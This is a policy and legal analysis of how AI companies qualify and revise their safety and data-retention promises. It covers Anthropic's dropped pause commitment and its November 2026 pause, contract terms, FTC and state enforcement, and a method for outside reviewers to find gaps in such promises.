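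According to Karnofsky, the old approach assumed that a model would cross a visible line, and that the company could then pause and show the world why. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help with chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. A company that paused there would be asking others to respond to a danger it couldn't demonstrate, and he thinks it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

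The old policy would also have required protection against government-backed hackers once models reached its next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff therefore had a goal they couldn't meet, which added to the pressure to find that no model had crossed a threshold.

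He contrasts this with the goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons, which was difficult but possible. That goal gave many teams a shared reason to do work they would otherwise have put off. He concludes that ambitious, achievable goals change what a company does, while impossible ones mostly distort its judgment.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors kept going. Like other defences based on competition, this one is weaker for accidents caused by Anthropic's own models than for misuse.

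### What critics answer

Many critics care less about whether the new policy is wise than about what Anthropic let people believe. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Another pointed out that Karnofsky himself had written a report in favour of if-then commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and says the promises Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

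Karnofsky notes that the policy always allowed revisions and included a warning that competitors' behaviour might prompt them, but he concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. People may have taken jobs at the company, or opposed stricter laws, partly because of that impression. They could learn from the company's right to amend the policy that the promise might change, but not how likely that was.

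In July 2024, as Gallagher recounts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not fund a developer that kept sacrificing profits. Their prediction supports the critics' distrust, but it also supports Karnofsky's view that a company's promise to pause alone for a long time was never credible.

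GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep, but fears that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, since he doesn't believe any leading company would have paused for long because of such a policy.

His argument about the grey zone is a good reason to change what triggers a pause, but a weaker reason to stop promising any pause in ordinary competition. A company could promise a short pause that doesn't depend on first proving the danger to the world.

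### Later revisions and the pause of November 2026

Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026, and none restored the old promise. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit, which added no duty. Version 3.2 made a more substantial change. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and have a say over who carries them out. Version 3.4 narrowed guaranteed access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but required Anthropic to disclose where it had cut the public versions.

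In November, Anthropic paused anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt to AI development but argued that companies had to slow down. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it put back the training of its next generation by at least six weeks and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, also describes a delay in training, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, ties the six weeks to the release. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused general releases until it improved its misuse filters and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

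The episode counts against the view that a company that hasn't promised to stop never will. It also complicates Kaplan's argument, since Anthropic now thought some delay was worthwhile even if competitors carried on. The company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause, which is closer to what Karnofsky feared.

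Nobody could have required Anthropic to pause, and it can end the pause when it likes. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants lawmakers to consider blocking the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also bind competitors. Anthropic's position is therefore more consistent than it may look, but no such law exists yet to replace the promise.

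### The July 2026 index

For its July index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts called the weakened promises to pause a "moving goalpost" and concluded that the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Some of the four companies had made their restraint depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, a B−, followed by OpenAI with a C+, Google with a C and Meta with a C−. The grades alone don't show that Anthropic had dropped the most famous promise. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse that change.

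Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Because the grades involve judgment, this is a reason to treat them with caution. It matters less for the finding that the wording changed, which Anthropic itself acknowledges.

One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text doesn't support a claim that strong. The company has to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and Karnofsky denies that it will proceed regardless of the danger. But the text would allow Anthropic to release a model it considered dangerous in absolute terms, if it judged that competitors' models made the added risk small.

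### When an exception makes a promise last

Governments faced a similar problem with trade agreements, which often contain escape clauses. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), by the political scientists B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, explains these clauses as a response to uncertainty. A government that promises low tariffs can't know when an industry at home will demand protection, and without an escape clause it may have to abandon the agreement when that happens. The clause lets it raise a tariff for a while, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. The penalty has to be large enough to stop governments from using the clause routinely, but not so large that they prefer to leave the agreement.

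A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work for a safety promise. Suppose the cost of keeping the promise varies each year and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, while abandoning it for good costs the company 90 in lost trust. Each year, the company chooses the option that costs least.

| Price of using the exception for a year | What the company does | Average years out of ten in which it keeps the promise |
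| --- | --- | --- |
| No exception exists | Keeps the promise until a year costs more than 90, then abandons it | 5.9 |
| 0 | Uses the exception every year | 0 |
| 40 | Uses it when the promise costs more than 40 | 4 |
| 80 | Uses it when the promise costs more than 80 | 8 |
| 95 | Never uses it, because abandoning the promise is cheaper | 5.9 |

Without an exception, the company has a 90% chance of keeping the promise each year, so the promise has only a 35% chance of lasting all ten years (0.9^10). On average, the company keeps it for about 5.9 years (0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^10). An exception that costs 80 does better because the company can miss a bad year without giving up the promise, but one that costs 40 does worse than having no exception. In this example, an exception helps only if it costs between about 59 and 90.

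A company that uses an exception in its own framework doesn't have to compensate anyone, whereas a country that uses an escape clause in a trade agreement may have to compensate its trading partners or accept retaliation. The company faces consequences only when customers, employees, investors or regulators find out and react, so using an exception that outsiders can't see has almost no consequences.

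METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, met this test as written. A company could continue development if competitors' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own progress was no longer safe.

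Karnofsky now thinks this would not have worked. He expects that a company using the exception today would alarm nobody, and would teach other developers that they can drop such commitments when they become inconvenient. If he is right, making the exception's use visible is not enough, because the consequences for the company also depend on whether anyone reacts. His grey zone suggests another flaw. The exception required a company to declare an immediate danger, and Anthropic didn't have the evidence to do so. Rewriting the policy was easier than using the exception, much as in the last row of the table.

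The comparison with trade has limits. Trading partners can retaliate with tariffs, but the public has no similar way to retaliate against an AI company. A catastrophe may also be irreversible, unlike a bad year for tariffs. The average number of years a promise is kept is a poor measure if breaking it for one year could do most of the harm. A company will often have the most to lose from pausing when its model is unusually powerful, so it may be most tempted to use its exception when the promise matters most.

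### Who decides what the text leaves open

The theory of incomplete contracts gives a different reason for loose wording. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed it from the observation that no contract can provide for every future event and no court can check every condition the parties might want. The remaining cases depend on who has the right to decide, which the theory calls residual control.

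This supports flexibility where nobody can yet write a good rule. A company can't specify today the right test for an ability that no model has, and Anthropic's trouble with its safety buffer illustrates the difficulty. But the company should not necessarily decide everything the text leaves open. If one party to a contract holds all the residual control, the other is exposed whenever their interests differ. The public bears much of the risk from a dangerous model and usually has no say in how a company interprets its own framework.

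Anthropic gives some control to people outside its management. If the company proceeds with a risky model largely because competitors are doing the same, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also describe how Anthropic compares with its competitors and what it did to warn the public. These conditions put a real burden on using the exception, though a lighter one than METR proposed.

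The Trust can veto a report, but under the governance section of Anthropic's policy, the board can change the policy "in consultation with" the Trust, without needing its consent. If the Trust refused to approve a report, the board could amend the policy to remove the Trust's veto, though it would have to publish the change by the date it took effect. Karnofsky disputes the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, since he spent a year pushing for version 3.0. But it took a year because he met resistance inside the company, and the written rules don't guarantee that the next person will meet as much.

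### The test applied

The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Change or exception | Can outsiders see it? | What it costs the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's longer interval between tests, 2024 | Yes, with reasons and an admission of lateness | Little, but little was at stake |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | Yes, with reasons | Some suspicion about the timing |
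| Anthropic's removal of the promise to pause, 2026 | Yes, with long explanations | Heavy criticism once, but no further price for each later decision not to pause |
| Anthropic's exception for competitors' risks | Yes, in a risk report that it may partly redact | Approval by the board and the Trust |
| xAI's exemption for coding models | Only after the release | Nothing under the framework |
| Google's condition about what it believes | Only if Google discloses its reasoning | Nothing under the framework |

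OpenAI's exception for competitors' releases would also pass on visibility, because the company has to acknowledge publicly that it has used it.

The longer test interval is the easiest change to defend. xAI's exemption is the hardest, because the company created it after a model had failed, and the company faced no penalty for using it. Google's condition could be reasonable each time Google applies it, but outsiders would have to trust that it was.

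Escape-clause theory gives little support to Anthropic's removal of its pause promise, though the company acted openly and its reasons deserve to be taken seriously. The theory explains why a company should be able to break a promise in a bad year and then return to it, whereas Anthropic ended its promise because of ordinary competition. It could have made a narrower change by promising to pause for a fixed number of weeks whenever it could no longer show that a model's risks were low, and to publish its reasons before resuming. It delayed for about that long in November without having promised to, so it evidently considered such a delay manageable.

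## When can a qualified promise be enforced?

Who can enforce a promise depends on where the company made it and how it worded it. A business customer can enforce the terms of its contract, regulators can act against a company that misleads the public, and since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. However, nobody could have sued Anthropic if it had decided against its November pause.

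### One retention promise in three documents

Suppose a bank sends its clients' letters to Claude through Anthropic's API, on the standard commercial terms, and wants to know when Anthropic will delete them. The clearest answer is in a help article, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, where Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs automatically within 30 days of receiving or generating them. The exceptions include legal duties, separate agreements and enforcement of its usage policy. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat, it keeps the classification scores for up to seven years.

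The privacy policy doesn't help the bank because it excludes data Anthropic processes for commercial customers and refers readers to the customer's own policy (clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, 2026). ConductAtlas reports that the July 2026 version kept this exclusion.

The contract also has a 30-day deadline, but it is counted from the day the contract ends. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), an attachment about privacy and security, requires the company to delete customer data within that time.

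| Document | When Anthropic promises to delete the letters | Main exceptions | Part of the contract? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help article | Within 30 days of receiving them | Legal duties, separate agreements, usage-policy enforcement | Probably not |
| Privacy policy | No promise about business customers' data | | No |
| Commercial Terms | "Promptly" after the bank asks | Legal duties, automated backups | Yes |
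| Data Processing Addendum | Within 30 days of the contract ending | Legal duties, disputes, fighting harmful use | Yes |

If the bank sends a letter on March 10, 2026 and its contract ends on December 31, 2027, the deletion deadline promised in the help article is April 9, 2026. The addendum's deadline is January 30, 2028, almost 22 months later. The bank could get the letter deleted sooner by asking, but would see no reason to ask if it trusted the help article.

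The bank has another argument. Anthropic may process personal data only to provide or maintain its services and on the customer's documented instructions, and storing data counts as processing. Keeping the letters for a year with no purpose connected to the service would probably breach that rule. Anthropic could reply that the addendum's schedule gives the storage period as "the term of the Agreement".

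The exceptions also differ in how much they allow. After the contract ends, Anthropic may keep data only if doing so is "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". The help article allows any flagged chat to be stored for up to two years. A harmless letter flagged by mistake would meet the help article's condition, but the bank could argue that keeping it isn't necessary to combat harmful use.

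### Which documents belong to the contract

A contract can make another document part of itself by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Anthropic's Commercial Terms incorporate its data processing addendum, usage policy, supported regions policy, service-specific terms and pricing page, but don't name its help articles. The terms also have an entire-agreement clause, under which the contract and the documents it incorporates replace all other understandings about the service, so the help article's 30-day promise is probably not a term of the contract. Anthropic also promises to email customers when it updates the main contract documents, but that promise doesn't cover help articles.

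The article could still matter in a dispute. California law governs the contract for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California courts can use outside evidence to interpret an ambiguous term. In *Riverisland* (2013), the state's supreme court also held that a written agreement doesn't prevent a party from proving that the other side obtained it by fraud. To prove fraud, the bank would need to show more than a broken promise, for example that Anthropic never intended to delete the data on time.

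In its old Business Terms, OpenAI made one of its web pages part of the contract by agreeing to process and store customer content "in accordance with our Enterprise privacy commitments". The May 2025 Services Agreement omits that sentence, but OpenAI still warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation", which includes documentation it makes publicly available. A customer could argue that this covers a help page about data retention, though OpenAI could answer that the word means technical manuals. Anthropic gives no similar warranty and provides its services "as is".

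A customer's own settings may be easier to enforce than either company's help pages. In a data processing addendum that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2025) agreed to process customer data only on the customer's instructions, which include choices made in the product's configuration tools. If an administrator sets a 90-day retention limit, OpenAI has a contractual duty to respect it. But the addendum covers only personal data, so a manufacturer that uploads a secret formula has to rely on the main agreement, which requires OpenAI to keep the formula confidential and delete it within 30 days of termination.

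Entire-agreement clauses are common. ConductAtlas' *Agreement supersedes all prior agreements* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's current contract has one and counts clauses of the same type on 298 of 352 platforms. The count is rough because the examples from other companies include clauses about different matters.

### Which document prevails

When two parts of a contract conflict, an order-of-precedence clause decides which one applies. Anthropic's data processing addendum prevails over its Commercial Terms. OpenAI ranks the order form (which records a particular purchase) first, then its service-specific terms, the main agreement and its general policies. A customer that wants a firm retention promise from OpenAI should therefore have it written into the order form.

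The main agreement ranks the order form first, but OpenAI's service-specific terms state that they control if they conflict with the customer's agreement. If the order form promised no storage for some feature and the service-specific terms allowed storage, each side could point to a clause in its favour. An arbitrator would probably prefer the order form, because of that ranking and because the two sides may have negotiated it.

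Anthropic's Service Specific Terms use this kind of drafting for its covered models. Customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review data from those models, and that this "supersedes any modified retention commitments (e.g., ZDR)". A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) might argue that the data processing addendum (DPA) takes precedence over this clause. Anthropic seems to have tried to avoid that conflict by writing the clause as a supplement to the whole agreement, "including the DPA". The customer also had to turn retention on before using the models, so a claim for breach would be weak.

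### Who can change the contract

Both companies can amend their standard contracts without a customer's signature, but the limits on that power differ.

| Contract | How the company can change it | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Commercial Terms | By posting an update, with 30 days' notice unless the law has changed | No retroactive effect |
| Anthropic's Data Processing Addendum | On reasonable notice | Only changes that data protection law requires |
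| OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025) | By posting an update | 30 days' notice for changes OpenAI considers material; no effect on signed order forms, except for new features |
| OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers | By posting an update, for minor changes only | Material changes need both parties' signatures |

OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" whether a change is material. It could treat a longer retention period as immaterial and apply it the day it posts the update, although a customer could argue that OpenAI could not honestly reach that judgment.

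A deletion promise in Anthropic's addendum should last longer than one in the Commercial Terms, because Anthropic can amend the addendum only when the law requires it. Anthropic might respond that the definition of the Commercial Terms includes the addendum, so its general power to amend covers both, but the order of precedence favours the customer.

The federal version shows that OpenAI can accept a contract it can't change on its own. OpenAI also dropped mandatory arbitration for federal buyers. A government has more bargaining power than most customers, and procurement law restricts the terms it can accept.

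In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a phone customer was not bound by new terms the company had only posted on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk of a similar ruling by having customers agree in advance that posting an update can count as notice.

### How a court reads unclear terms

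If a contract term has two reasonable meanings and nothing else settles which one applies, courts traditionally choose the meaning less favourable to the party that wrote it. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, and it is part of California's Civil Code. Suppose a contract written by Anthropic requires it to destroy the bank's letters "promptly" on request, and Anthropic takes 60 days. If both sides' readings of "promptly" were reasonable, the rule would favour the bank.

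Anthropic's Commercial Terms exclude the rule that unclear wording is read against the party that drafted it. A court must interpret the text "with neither party considered the drafter", although Anthropic wrote it and most customers accept it unchanged. The same clause provides that "for example", "including" and "or" are "not limiting", so a customer can't easily argue that a list of permitted actions is complete. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no similar clause, so its customers are in a better position when the wording is unclear.

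### What the bank could recover

Suppose the bank pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and loses $5 million from a leak of letters that Anthropic should have deleted. The contract limits Anthropic's liability to the fees from the previous 12 months, so the bank could recover at most 4% of its loss. The contract also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, even if Anthropic breached confidentiality.

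OpenAI has the same 12-month cap, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also allows claims for indirect losses after a breach of confidentiality. With either company, the bank would usually have to go to arbitration, which is private, so its case might not help the next customer.

A court order to delete the letters could help the bank more than damages would. Anthropic's terms let either side seek one. The bank would first need evidence that Anthropic still had the letters. It can audit Anthropic's compliance with the data processing addendum at its own expense, usually no more than once a year. The bank's clients have fewer options. OpenAI, for example, expressly rules out contract claims by third parties, so the people whose letters the bank uploaded couldn't use the contract to force OpenAI to delete them.

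### Military use: a public limit and a contract

OpenAI's order of precedence also covers its usage policies, which publicly limit how customers may use its models. These policies rank last, even in the federal agreement, so an order form could permit something they prohibit.

OpenAI published part of its contract with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, in February 2026. It said publicly that using its technology to direct autonomous weapons was a red line. The published clause is narrower. It bars the department from using the system to independently direct such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve every strike.

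OpenAI argued that other protections support the red line, including running the models only in the cloud with its own safety systems. These protections may work well in practice. But if the department used a model in a weapon for which department policy did not require human control, OpenAI would struggle to show a breach of that clause.

### Deception law and the overall impression

An individual user often has no contract claim. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, exclude the privacy policy from the agreement, so a user who relies on a deletion promise in that policy has to look to consumer-protection law.

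Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It looks at the overall impression, so a literally true statement can be deceptive.

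This test treats ambiguity much as *contra proferentem* does. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. The FTC could use surveys as evidence of how people understand a claim. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, for example, most people misunderstood what opting out of a "sale" of their data would prevent.

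A disclaimer can correct a claim if people are likely to notice and understand it. It should be near the claim and equally prominent, because fine print elsewhere usually doesn't correct a misleading headline. "By default we don't train on your chats" is harder to challenge because it includes its qualifier. "We don't train on your chats", with an exception for feedback on another page, would be riskier. The "by default" wording could still mislead if a company made the default very easy to change by accident.

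In January 2024, FTC staff published a post warning AI companies to honour their privacy and confidentiality promises, including promises not to train on customer data. They wrote that this applies to promises made in a company's terms, its advertising or an online marketplace, and warned against getting around them indirectly. An entire-agreement clause therefore wouldn't protect a company from the FTC if its help page made a false promise.

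A second post, in February 2024, warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms. Anthropic's 2025 reversal of its consumer default mostly avoids this problem, since the company announced the change and showed users a notice. Its July 2026 rewording of the opt-out is closer to what staff described, since the company left it out of its summary of changes.

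The FTC enforced a deletion promise against Everalbum, the developer of the photo app Ever. Everalbum had told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept the photos indefinitely. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the company to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' images. Losing a model could cost an AI company much more than a fine.

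After the two posts, the agency's best-known AI cases through 2025 concerned other kinds of claims. In September 2024 it announced actions against several businesses, including DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed 98% accuracy for an AI-text detector that scored 53% in testing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, such as how the companies use personal information from conversations. These orders were for a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In December 2025 the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, which suggests it had become less willing to restrict AI products.

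Private citizens can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation once a company has broken an FTC order.

### When a promise is too vague to rely on

A company accused of breaking a promise can argue that it was puffery, the American legal term for a statement no reasonable person would rely on. The usual examples are boasts like "the best coffee in town", but courts have also applied the idea to corporate policies. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that investors couldn't base a fraud claim on a health insurer's general statements about integrity and legal compliance.

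Discretionary language can also defeat a contract claim. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for research, passengers sued over its online privacy statement. A federal court ruled in 2004 that the statement was not a contract, partly because the wording let Northwest decide which information was relevant and which third parties might need it. The passengers also hadn't claimed to have read the statement.

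These cases suggest that general safety language gives outsiders very little to enforce. A company that promises "robust" controls can argue that the word is only an opinion. That defence would be weak if the company knew facts that contradicted the claim, for example because its own auditors had found the controls broken. A deletion deadline of 30 days or xAI's 50% limit on lying is much harder to dismiss as puffery, because anyone with the data can check it, but this does not by itself give anyone a legal right to enforce it.

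### Laws that enforce companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI give legal weight to frameworks that companies write themselves. The two state laws apply to developers above the compute and revenue thresholds described earlier.

| Law | Key dates | What the company must do with its framework | Highest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
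| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish it and comply with it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish it and follow it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | If it signs the Code, give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and follow it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

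Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show this by other means. The Commission enforces the Act's duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, so a breach of the Code matters mainly as evidence of a breach of the Act.

Penalties vary greatly. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was near $20 billion. At that rate, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $600 million. California's total could grow if a single failure counted as many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework remains legally unclear.

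Whether a qualified promise can be enforced depends largely on the framework's wording. If the wording leaves decisions to the company's discretion, the company has little to violate. Ambiguity may also protect a company more under SB 53 than in a contract dispute, because courts are often reluctant to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule.

For example, whether OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex depends on which reading of OpenAI's framework is right. Only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalty, so the Midas Project can't sue under the law to settle that question.

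SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition could apply to claims outside the official framework, such as a blog post that describes tests the company never ran. It gives much less protection against a change of plan, because a sincere promise doesn't become false when the company later drops it. The law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

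### Anthropic's binding and voluntary texts

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic has made only its vague commitments legally binding and kept the detailed ones in the voluntary policy.

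Anthropic said in December 2025 that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would reflect what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. There is a good case for keeping voluntary policies separate from legal requirements. A company that faces penalties for every ambitious goal it misses will set fewer of them, and companies can use voluntary policies to test ideas that lawmakers might adopt later.

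That argument justifies keeping some goals voluntary, but not putting so few firm safeguards in the binding document. Anthropic could have made its most settled practices binding and left the experimental ones in the other document. The fines alone are too small to explain its caution. It might worry more about a public finding that it had broken the law and the private lawsuits that could follow.

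The separation also affects audits. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework would probably say yes, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. Someone other than the company could write the standard instead. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which governments set the required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of meeting them.

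The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detail is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers probably shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies that the standards would bind. An independent standards body would address both concerns, but it would still need experts who understand the newest models, and many of those experts work for the companies.

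### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

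California's main statute of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts can order a company to stop a practice even if the plaintiff has no contract with it. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be difficult when the main harm they fear is a future catastrophe. They also have to persuade a judge that developing a lawful product is unfair because its makers consider it dangerous.

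Careful qualifiers in companies' safety frameworks are a weaker defense against this claim than against a claim for a broken promise. The plaintiffs are using the executives' warnings as evidence of danger, and a warning can be evidence of danger even if the company never promised to act on it.

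## How can outside reviewers find the gaps in a promise?

A regulator or a customer can act on a broken promise only after somebody notices the breach, and outsiders usually have only public documents to work from. Reading those documents methodically can show what a promise leaves out and how it has changed, and software can do some of the searching. Reviewers need access that the public doesn't have to find out whether the company kept the promise.

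### A review in eight steps

1. Archive every relevant document with its date, and keep a copy of the original page as well as the text.
2. Split the text into single promises, since one sentence can contain several.
3. Label the parts of each promise: who acts, how firm the verb is, what the promise covers, its conditional triggers and carve-outs, any deadline, who judges compliance and who can amend it.
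4. Follow each important term to its definition, in other documents if necessary, and mark the terms that have none.
5. List conflicts between documents, and check whether an order-of-precedence clause settles them.
6. Compare the text with earlier versions.
7. Test the text on concrete cases. At least two people should decide separately what the promise requires in each.
8. Ask the company about the unclear cases, and record its answer or its silence.

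Reviewers split a promise into separate claims early because people label combined claims inconsistently. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) examined statements that companies made when they first sold shares to the public. Of 459 claims that labellers disagreed on how to categorize, 53% contained one claim nested in another and 45% had ambiguous wording.

### The steps applied to a testing promise

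OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has separate clauses on outside tests of what a model can do and outside attempts to break its safeguards. Under the second clause, OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate its safeguards if it "deems" that a deployment warrants this and if "high quality" testing is available. OpenAI adds that it "may" seek such tests, particularly for models above its High threshold.

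The reviewer archives the framework and splits the clause in two. Only the first sentence is a promise, because "may" commits OpenAI to nothing.

| Part | OpenAI's wording | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Third parties | How independent they must be |
| What they test | Safeguards | Which ones, and how hard the testers must try |
| Triggers | OpenAI thinks testing is warranted, and good testing is available | OpenAI judges both |
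| Deadline | None | Whether testing comes before release |
| Consequence | None | Whether OpenAI must publish the results or act on them |
| Amendment | By OpenAI alone | How long the promise will last |

The framework defines "High" for each type of risk but sets no standard for "warrants" or "high quality". The reviewer should also check whether rules elsewhere fill a gap. For example, the framework separately requires sufficient safeguards, so OpenAI could not simply ignore a test that broke them, even though this clause sets no consequence for failure.

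The White House Accord that OpenAI signed in September 2026 partly overlaps with the clause. Unlike the clause, it requires outside assessment even if OpenAI doesn't think a deployment warrants it. But an auditor could satisfy the Accord without ever attacking the safeguards, so it doesn't guarantee the kind of test that the clause describes.

The clause was firmer in the framework's first edition, a beta from December 2023. In it, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and the matching safeguards, though OpenAI could choose how often. In the 2025 edition, it can also choose whether outside testing happens.

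The reviewer then tries the clause on invented cases:

| Case | What the clause requires |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI rates a model High, trusts its own tests and releases it | Nothing |
| OpenAI wants an outside test, but every suitable firm is busy for two months | Nothing |
| OpenAI arranges an outside test for the month after release | Unclear, because there is no deadline |
| The tester is a company in which OpenAI owns a stake | Unclear, because "third party" might include it |
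| Testers break the safeguards, and OpenAI releases the model anyway | Nothing more, though OpenAI may have broken its rule on sufficient safeguards |

The clause requires a test only when OpenAI has already decided that one is warranted, so the text alone doesn't show whether it covers none of OpenAI's releases, all of them, or some number in between. Reviewers could ask the company how many releases since April 2025 it thought warranted outside testing, and how many of those didn't get it because no suitable tester was available. It may be worth asking more than once, since Google told the Midas Project about its additional tests of Deep Think only after a second inquiry.

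### How Open Terms Archive and Watchtower track changes

Open Terms Archive automates much of the archiving and comparison. A contributor specifies a document's web address and the part of the page that holds the terms. Software then fetches the page several times a day and saves a snapshot. It then filters out details that change by themselves, such as relative dates and tracking codes in links, and records a new version if the remaining text has changed. Anyone can open the history and see the deleted words in red.

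Snapshots also let volunteers fix the archive's own mistakes. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains that if a badly written filter cuts off a paragraph, a volunteer can correct the filter and extract the text again from the snapshot.

The archive's current collection on generative AI covers 56 documents from 12 services. A server in Germany has checked them twice a day since November 11, 2025. The collection tracks the terms for the European Union, so it can miss wording that a company shows only to Americans. It also misses privately negotiated contracts and any help page that nobody has added. If the two daily checks are 12 hours apart, a paragraph that stays online for three hours has a 25% chance of appearing in the record.

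Continuity is another weakness. An earlier generative-AI collection began in a research programme at the French university Sciences Po, and volunteers took it over when the project ended.

The software shows which words changed, but a person has to work out what the change means. For example, in the memo on Claude's August 2025 privacy policy, Wheeler noted that Anthropic had also added device location to the data it collects automatically. That change was unrelated to training, so a reader following the argument about the new default could easily have missed it.

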